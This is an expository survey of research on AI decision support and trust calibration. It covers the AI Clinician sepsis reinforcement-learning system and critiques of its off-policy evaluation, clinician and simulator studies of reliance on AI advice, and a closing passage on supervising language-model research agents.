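*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The system could not experiment on patients, so it used reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital.

The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block by 48 variables, such as heart rate, age and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The researchers then counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. These counts gave the same kind of probabilities as in ACAS X,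 but based on past treatment instead of engineers' assumptions. Survival for 90 days scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. An algorithm called policy iteration calculated the value of a policy, switched each state to the action that had the highest calculated value, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing.

The researchers tested the policy on records from 128 other hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors, and less fluid on average than the doctors gave. Its estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment.

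The policy is a table with 750 rows, so anyone can look up the recommended dose for a state. It is harder to understand what a state means, because each one groups patients who are alike on dozens of measurements, and doctors have no name for such a group. To show that the policy was sensible, the researchers trained separate models to predict who would receive each drug, and ranked the variables by their importance to the prediction. This ranking roughly explains the policy as a whole, but it does not explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose.

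### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The 84.5 points are an estimate from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Estimating the value of one policy from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended. The weight of one patient's record is

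w = the product, over all time blocks, of π_new(a | s) ÷ π_doctors(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s, and a is the action the patient actually received. If R is the patient's final reward, the estimated value of the new policy is

Σ wR ÷ Σ w.

If the new policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement with the doctor makes the patient's weight zero, which removes the patient from the calculation. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, the chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy for all 13 blocks of a stay is 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000.

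Gottesman and colleagues, who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, showed that this can leave very little data. They trained a similar policy and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, the test could use only 167 patients.

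The patients who remain can also be unusually healthy. Imagine that 50 patients with mild sepsis receive neither treatment and two die, while 50 with severe sepsis receive both and 20 die. Under the doctors' policy, 22% die. To evaluate a policy of never treating anyone, importance sampling keeps only the untreated patients, so its estimate is that 4% would die. On the AI Clinician's scale, never treating would score 92 points and the doctors' policy would score 56.

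Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician its developers had built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They suspected that the same bias that produced this result affected the AI policy's score. They also objected to grouping patient data into four-hour blocks. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the record may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it.

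Jeter's team built a version of the AI Clinician themselves because they could not get the code. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below target. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that a single case from it proved nothing about theirs. That objection seems fair. They also defended the 90-day reward, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival.

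Their answer on the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They agreed that its score was meaningless because it came only from the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy could not have the same problem because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. This shows that their policy does not simply avoid treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match it were typical. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, at least 95% of doctors had done something else, so the records contain little evidence about what would happen if doctors followed the advice.

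The second argument in the 2018 study was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the doses given to survivors will tend to be close to the recommendations of any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

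To test how much a policy depends on the way patients are grouped, they also clustered the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices. A doctor who had learned to predict one version would have had to start again with the next, as with the separately trained Hanabi agents.

Komorowski and colleagues accept that the AI Clinician is not ready for use on patients, and say they never claimed it was. One way to find faults before a system is used on patients is to have clinicians review individual cases. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), clinicians review the courses that a model predicts for patients if its own treatment policy is followed. An implausible recovery can reveal an error that the overall score does not show.

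### Ignoring, negotiating and trusting

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of how clinicians would use the AI Clinician's advice. The researchers rebuilt the system with newer records and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patient cases on a screen. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

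The clinicians treated the first patient without the AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text. The third came with a chart of the five variables that had contributed most to the patient's state, and the fourth with a chart comparing five treatments by the AI's score and by how often doctors had chosen them. The researchers found four patterns in what people said:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
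|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of it every time |

A negotiator might agree to a vasopressor but add fluids, or agree with the plan but wait two hours to see whether fluids alone would work. Even these clinicians made half their decisions without any influence from the AI. They rated its advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while everyone else rated it 2.8.

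The explanations changed clinicians' opinions of the advice more than their decisions. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of variables than with text alone, and said it raised their confidence more. But their choices matched the AI's about 42% of the time with all three forms of advice, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. They also found cases harder with the comparison of treatments than with no AI. The study was small, and everyone saw the four displays in the same order, so some of these differences may come from growing familiarity.

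The chart of variables showed only why the AI had put a patient in a certain state, not why patients in that state should receive a certain dose. One physician had assumed that the AI was using the pressure in a large vein, saw that the chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and had to guess at the connection. The dose levels were also a problem. The AI's third level of fluids was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her".

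Clinicians generally trusted or doubted the AI to the same degree whatever type of patient they were treating. This is poor calibration in the stronger sense, but they had no information that would have let them do better. They did know about things that the AI's data would never contain. Eleven said they would examine the patient first, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help. Like the doctor who knows which patients take their medication, they could have good reasons for overriding the AI.

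### Explanations that doctors rated and explanations that moved them

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, directly measured how recommendations affected doses. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for patients from the Boston records. Each doctor saw different patients under four conditions: the patient's data alone, the data plus the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the data plus the AI Clinician's doses, and the data plus the AI Clinician's doses and an explanation.

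The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The average shift for the vasopressor was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. These figures count changes in either direction from what doctors prescribed without help, so they measure how much the advice influenced doctors, but not whether doctors followed it or whether the new doses were better.

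The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. Again, this describes how the patient was grouped, not why the dose was recommended, and some doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice any more closely, so Nagendran's team doubts that ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations. The result shows that designers can't infer from ratings how much an explanation influences doctors. But a doctor could also find an explanation useful because it gave a good reason to reject the advice, and that would not appear as agreement.

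### Improving on poor advice

Studying how doctors handle wrong advice requires a standard for what is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, used advice written by the researchers and counted only extreme under- or overdosing as unsafe, partly because the effect of a specific dose is hard to establish. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rate every available treatment for six difficult patients, then compared the experts' top choices with the decisions of 228 US physicians.

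Their AI is easier to describe than the AI Clinician. It finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. A doctor can understand that comparison, although a neural network determines which patients count as similar. But with twelve possible treatments, each has only about eight cases on average, and doctors may have given the stronger treatments to patients who looked sicker.

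In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients, this AI did better than the doctors overall. Its advantage disappeared in complicated cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely, and these are the cases where doctors most want help.

| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
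| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These similar treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than less similar ones. The researchers call this adjustment "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. One participant described feeling that someone was watching over them.

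However, unaided physicians also did much better than the AI, so those who saw its advice needed to do little more than keep their own judgement to beat it. The gain from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Physicians also adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. If an AI found a treatment that was better than experts believed, this experiment would count it as a mistake.

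### A narrower question, and a trial of a simple rule

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to one yes-or-no decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. The OVISS model recommends each hour whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

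The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the odds of death were 19% lower. For a patient with a 40% risk of dying, that would mean a risk of about 35%, the same difference as in the example at the start of this section.

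The model's yes-or-no output on whether to start vasopressin avoids the AI Clinician's strange dose levels. The researchers used SHAP to show which variables mattered when the model recommended starting, but this explains the policy only after the fact, and doctors still cannot read the policy itself. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the simple rules used for comparison start vasopressin unrealistically late, such as when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. They suggest a threshold of 0.25, or six hours after shock begins. A model that recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone might do no better than a one-line rule to start early, which doctors could read.

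They also question the size of the benefit. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a reduction in deaths of about 5%, with a margin of error that includes no effect, while the OVISS figure corresponds to roughly 12% for the patient above. The records lacked important information, such as whether the patient had received the right antibiotics. An unrecorded factor linked to both the use of vasopressin and the risk of death, by at least 46% each, could explain the whole benefit. For example, doctors who started vasopressin early might also have given the right antibiotics sooner. The reward is also a concern, because it subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so many small improvements could in principle outweigh a death.

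The OVISS team tested for hidden factors in several ways, including checks on outcomes that vasopressin could not plausibly affect, but these tests do not replace a trial. Critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers planned to introduce the model in real clinical settings. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues still described existing evaluations of sepsis treatment systems as studies of the AI's output alone or of whether clinicians accepted it.

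*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes an ongoing trial of a much simpler policy. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two rules. One recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other when it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from either rule. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support OVISS's general advice to start vasopressin earlier, but not the model's decisions about individual patients.

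### Understanding the reasoning or proving the benefit

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. By the same standard, a treatment policy would need a randomised trial showing that patients do better, but nobody would have to understand its reasoning. Many clinicians lean towards this view. A participant in the 2023 interviews by Sivaraman and colleagues said a study in a leading journal showing better outcomes would make the AI "kind of useful", and the doctors in the dosing experiment rated trial evidence as more important than observational evidence. Plausible reasoning has also often failed in sepsis treatment, since raising a patient's blood pressure does not necessarily save the patient.

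Gottesman and colleagues argue that experts need to be able to examine a policy because they can catch errors that don't show up in the statistics. Their own policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. A clinician can see at once that this is dangerous. The example strongly supports scrutiny before a trial, when developers and reviewers have time for it, but gives less support for explaining every dose at the bedside, where the explanations tested so far have changed decisions very little.

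The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but retraining can change most of a policy's recommendations, so a trial of one version may not apply to the next. A trial would also test the policy together with the doctors who use it. If half of them negotiate with its advice, a hospital where doctors follow the advice exactly could get a different result. And if doctors refuse to follow the system because it is unproven, its effects will be hard to measure.

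Trial evidence should still decide whether a hospital adopts a policy, because no explanation can show that patients will live longer. Doctors also need to know which patients the trial included and what the system cannot observe, so they can recognise a case it does not cover. Sivaraman and colleagues propose validating recommendations separately for particular types of patient, which would give doctors an error boundary they could not have learned from experience. A threshold like the one being tested in Utah and Idaho is simple enough both to test and to remember. A policy that doctors can't read would have to save more lives than such a rule to justify its use, and showing that it does would require a trial comparing the two.

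## Which explanations help operators calibrate trust: a spaceflight simulator study

In a simulator, researchers can decide in advance when an AI will fail and count how often operators follow it anyway, unlike in intensive care, where nobody can say for certain which of an AI's recommendations were wrong. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a simulated spaceflight task whose conditions changed as people worked. It looked at performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

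These outcomes often conflict, as they did in the Minecraft experiment, and even together they do not directly measure calibration. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare what operators do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong.

### Measuring reliance case by case

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A change that reduces one often increases the other, so a researcher needs to count both.

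Suppose an AI adviser recommends flying 100 landing trajectories, of which 80 are safe and 20 would destroy the probe. An operator reviews them first without explanations and then, in a second set with the same mix, with an explanation for each. The explanations make the operator trust the adviser more. These numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
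| Dangerous trajectories accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All trajectories accepted | 64% | 80% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the recommendations, and the adviser is right 80% of the time. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that the explanations had calibrated the operator's trust perfectly. But the operator is no better at telling safe trajectories from dangerous ones. The last row measures this ability with a formula from signal detection theory:

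d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting they are. In the example, the explanations only made the operator more willing to accept advice, right or wrong.

The explanations prevent 12 needless aborts but lead to four more lost probes, so they do more harm than good if losing a probe is more than three times as bad as aborting a safe landing.

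In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) measure calibration error as well as d′. They group cases by the AI's stated confidence. For each group, they take the gap between the AI's actual accuracy and the share of its answers that people judged correct. They then average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

This measure can mislead when people have to answer yes or no. If the AI is right in 70% of the cases in a group and people can't tell which ones, their best policy is to say "correct" every time. They will then be right in 70% of the cases but have a calibration error of 0.3. A person who says "correct" at random 70% of the time has no calibration error but judges only 58% of the cases correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A low error is therefore good evidence only if people's judgements are also accurate.

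### A simulated Mars landing

Srivastava and colleagues compared how much people relied on right and wrong advice in their Mars landing simulation. They ran two online experiments with 90 participants each. Participants needed no spaceflight experience but had to reach a set standard in practice rounds before working through ten scenarios with no time limit.

In each scenario, the participant studied six charts of a proposed trajectory, which showed variables such as heating and speed, and decided whether to execute or abort the landing. The AI then gave its recommendation, and the participant made a final decision. Some participants saw only the charts and the recommendation. Others first saw the conditions around Mars: the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third group also had to answer a question about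 each of these conditions.

The AI was always right in the first experiment. Before seeing its recommendation, participants who knew the conditions agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who did not. After seeing it, all the groups agreed about 90% of the time. The less informed participants caught up by deferring to the AI, so their final scores did not reflect how little they understood.

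In the second experiment, the AI was right in only 60% of scenarios and failed in particular weather, though participants did not know this. Those who had seen more of the conditions were significantly less likely to accept its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). Their average agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, while agreement with right advice rose towards 100%. An operator who reached both levels would decide correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one who always followed the AI, but would still accept 40% of its wrong recommendations.

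Participants who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. Their ratings of the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly from other participants' ratings (p = 0.48). Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the technique calibrated trust, but this is true only of participants' behavior, so a study that relied on the trust questionnaire would have missed the benefit.

The researchers describe their technique as changing the order in which people receive information, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The comparison group never saw the weather conditions that the AI's errors depended on, so they could at best infer the pattern from the trajectory charts. The informed participants also learned how the AI had judged the conditions, and that judgement was always correct. To test the effect of order, researchers would have to give everyone the same information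 and vary only whether it came before or after the recommendation.

Srivastava and colleagues also treat 60% agreement as the ideal with an AI that is right 60% of the time. That rate is necessary for perfect decisions but not sufficient. An operator who accepts four of six right recommendations and two of four wrong ones also agrees 60% of the time, but makes only six correct decisions out of ten, the same number as by following the AI blindly.

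More effort alone did not help. Some participants had to mark each trajectory chart as "good", "bad" or "maybe" before deciding. They tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating, and they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often. Information about the conditions seems to have been useful because it was relevant to when the AI would fail.

### Comparing types of explanation

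The Mars participants received context but no account of the AI's reasoning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six types of explanation, and a version with none, in a study of 286 people. The six types were the importance of each input, a confidence score given as a probability, a decision tree, a counterfactual, an explanation in ordinary language and a comparison with similar cases. Counterfactuals showed benefits, while confidence scores had shortcomings as explanations.

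This may be because a counterfactual can give the operator something to check. An operator who is told that the adviser would have recommended aborting if a dust storm had been closer to the landing site can look at where the storm is and consider whether its distance is the right thing to worry about. A score of 82% may help the operator decide whether to accept a recommendation, but it gives them nothing similar to check and adds little to their mental model of how the adviser works.

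The value of an explanation also depends on how hard the case is. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent. Each session included some cases with a fairly certain diagnosis and some without. People did worse on the uncertain cases, but the more advanced explanations improved their performance most on those cases. DARPA's explainable AI programme had reached a similar conclusion about hard tasks.

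Better performance can hide over-reliance, as in the example of the 100 trajectories. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews in two tasks and answered law school admission test questions in a third. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve performance further, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

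People may take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the answer is right. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which explanations with no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. An explanation that accurately describes the system can also give the operator more reason to accept a wrong decision if it is fluent and plausible.

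Operators under pressure may not read explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts said explanations were useful, but mostly in retrospect. They seldom requested one during the task because they were short of time, and they asked most often when the agent disagreed with their own first decision. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an expert who makes the same mistake as the agent sees no disagreement and so has no reason to ask. When the agent made decisions very fast, the experts felt they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

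### Confidence scores and how people relearn them

A confidence score is quick to read and, if it is accurate, shows the operator which recommendations to doubt. Ma and colleagues tested such a score in an experiment with 289 people, who predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 70% of the time. People working alone averaged 72.1% accuracy, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 72.0%. The display made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

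Even a well-calibrated score cannot prevent this, because a right answer and a wrong one can have the same score. Whether to follow the AI also depends on the operator's own ability. If the AI is 60% sure, an operator who would otherwise do no better than chance should still follow it.

Many systems also report confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. Neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, which would not matter much if operators could learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can, with 200 participants who each completed 50 trials. In each, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then an AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning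 how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, its confidence was typically about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. These figures were about 88% and 50% in the overconfident version, and about 50% and 12% in the underconfident one. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

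| Version | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. By then they were accepting 92% of its right answers, so they had not become suspicious of it in general. Unlike the change in the 100-trajectory example, this shows a real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

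To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two quantities, a baseline trust b and a sensitivity to confidence w. If the AI states a confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

After each trial, the person compares this belief with what happened. With g equal to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the updates are

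new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

where α is a learning rate. The researchers estimated separate rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers, but a single rate is enough to see how the model works. People started on average with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI said it was 90% sure, they believed it was right with a probability of about 89%. If it then turned out to be wrong, a learning rate of 0.1 would lower b to 0.51 and w to 0.49. The next time the AI said 90%, the person would believe it with a probability of 83%. An error at a stated confidence of 50% would change only b, because log(c ÷ (1 − c)) is then zero. Confident errors therefore teach people what the score means, while errors at 50% only affect how much they trust the AI in general.

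People had to make w negative to cope with reversed confidence, and 44% of them got 60% or fewer of their judgements right in the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% did this badly in each of the other versions. Among those who did this badly with reversed confidence, w had fallen to about zero, so they had learned to ignore the score but not to read it backwards.

These results suggest that operators can adjust to an AI that overstates its confidence, as long as that confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy. But the experiment made the learning unusually easy. The scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A real system's confident errors would be harder to tell from its confident successes, as Marvin's sometimes were in CAJA, and many operators get feedback much later, if at all.

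### Telling people about a system's limitations

Where feedback is slow or missing, designers can tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who had no medical role. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions. Every picture came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

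The introduction to the system came in five versions. One had no examples, and three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth also disclosed a limitation by showing that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness of the image could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion.

Only the disclosure made a fairly consistent difference, and it was a small one. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of how good the predictions were. Calibration differed significantly between the group that saw the disclosure and the group that saw no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. There was no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

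Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, probably because participants never found out whether a prediction was right. The contrast with the dot experiment suggests that operators need feedback more than exposure.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of pictures, and the choice of set explained around 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of this difference comes from how calibration is calculated, which is by comparing people's ratings with the AI's performance. If everyone rated every prediction 70%, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would be 20 points off, even though nobody had reacted to what they saw. The choice of set explained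 only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

Participants in the study may not have distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They rated the three separately, but the ratings were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. They also made no decisions about treatment or referral, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would have changed how they relied on the AI.

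### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it pushes people to think through a case they might otherwise leave to the AI. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance even when explanations were available, and sometimes improved the team's results.

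They can also reduce reliance on good advice, so Ma and colleagues used them selectively. The team recorded each person's answers to a few income questions, summarised them as a set of rules and let the person correct the rules. They estimated how likely the person was to be right about a new case by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers, and compared this estimate with the AI's confidence.

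They tried three ways of using the comparison. One group simply saw both estimates. For a second group, the AI gave its recommendation at once if it was more likely to be right, but waited for the person's answer if the person was more likely to be right. For the third, the AI withheld its recommendation altogether in that case.

| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's advice and confidence | 72.0% |
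| The AI's advice and both estimates | 75.8% |
| The AI's advice, sometimes after their own answer | 76.7% |
| The AI's advice, sometimes withheld | 75.4% |

Only the condition in the fourth row was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone (p = 0.027), though the other two came close. People in that group also accepted significantly less of the AI's wrong advice, and how often they accepted right advice did not change significantly. One participant said that when the AI answered first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment". But nearly half of the group said the order had little influence on them.

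The prompt appeared only when the person was likely to do better than the AI, so the experiment tested the prompt and its timing together. Prompting people in every case might have worked less well. When the AI was unsure but right, the group that had advice withheld did significantly worse than the group that saw the AI's confidence, probably because they often could not see the correct recommendation. About a quarter of the people who saw both estimates ignored them, and a similar share doubted that software could estimate their ability at all.

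Participants showed no clear preference for the designs that helped them. They found the system more complex when it showed both estimates or sometimes made them answer first. Their ratings of trust, satisfaction and willingness to use it again did not differ significantly between designs. As in the Minecraft experiment, ratings would have been a poor guide to the best design.

### What human-AI teams gain on average

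Ma and colleagues' best design beat both the person and the AI, which most teams do not do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people working without AI, but the stronger member alone would often have done better still.

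Results varied around this average. Teams tended to lose performance on decision tasks, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text. They also gained when the person was better than the AI to begin with, and lost when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

The 100-trajectory example shows how a team can lose this way. An operator who accepted every recommendation would be right about 80 trajectories. Without explanations, the operator is right about 68 (56 safe ones accepted and 12 dangerous ones rejected), and with explanations about 76. Explanations raise this score only because they make the operator defer more to an adviser that is usually right. As AI systems improve, more teams will be in this position, and a person who can't tell good advice from bad will lower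 the score by intervening. But the score counts all errors equally, so it doesn't reflect the loss of all 20 probes when the operator accepts everything.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a later review of experiments with robots, drones and space missions, found that good teamwork depended less on making the machine as independent as possible than on keeping a meaningful role for the person. It also cites research warning that people may become less able to notice and respond to failures as a machine's autonomy increases. The review does not pool results as Vaccaro and colleagues did, and its conclusion, though different, is compatible with theirs. An operator may add nothing on an average day and still be needed when the system fails, provided that they have kept enough understanding of the system to recognise the failure.

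One possible reason for the disappointing averages is that many experiments used tasks poorly suited to explanation. An explanation can improve discrimination only if the operator can check it. Members of the public cannot tell whether an AI used the right part of a mole image, so a map of the areas it used can make the prediction more persuasive but not easier to judge. By contrast, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which operators chose between plans for sending out unmanned vehicles. They could compare the plans by fuel use and by the time needed to reach and search an area. If an agent in such a task explains that it chose a vehicle for its speed, the operator can look up the speed and also notice that the vehicle lacks the fuel to return.

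The reply is partly convincing. It fits the Mars experiment, where people used weather information to catch errors the weather had caused, but it does not show that explanations help in general. The law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment contained everything a person needed to check the AI's reasoning, yet explanations still made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Checking also takes time, and an operator who has to redo most of the work to verify a recommendation gains little from the advice.

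## Language-model agents that explain themselves

An operator who wants to know why a language-model agent did something can ask it. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal, over many steps. Unlike ACAS X, which gives only an advisory, or AlphaZero, which gives only a move, an agent will discuss its plan, justify it and write a report at the end in its operator's language.

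The older difficulties remain. An agent's account of itself can be wrong, and the agent may be doing work that its operator could not do or check. Operators also have little time to learn how an agent behaves, because developers replace models every few months and each new version can invalidate what operators have learned, as updates to Marvin did in CAJA.

### How people supervise agents in late 2026

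OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's own agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

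These rates give staff a rough error boundary. But staff who know that agents fail at three-quarters of a certain kind of coding task still have to find out which quarter succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

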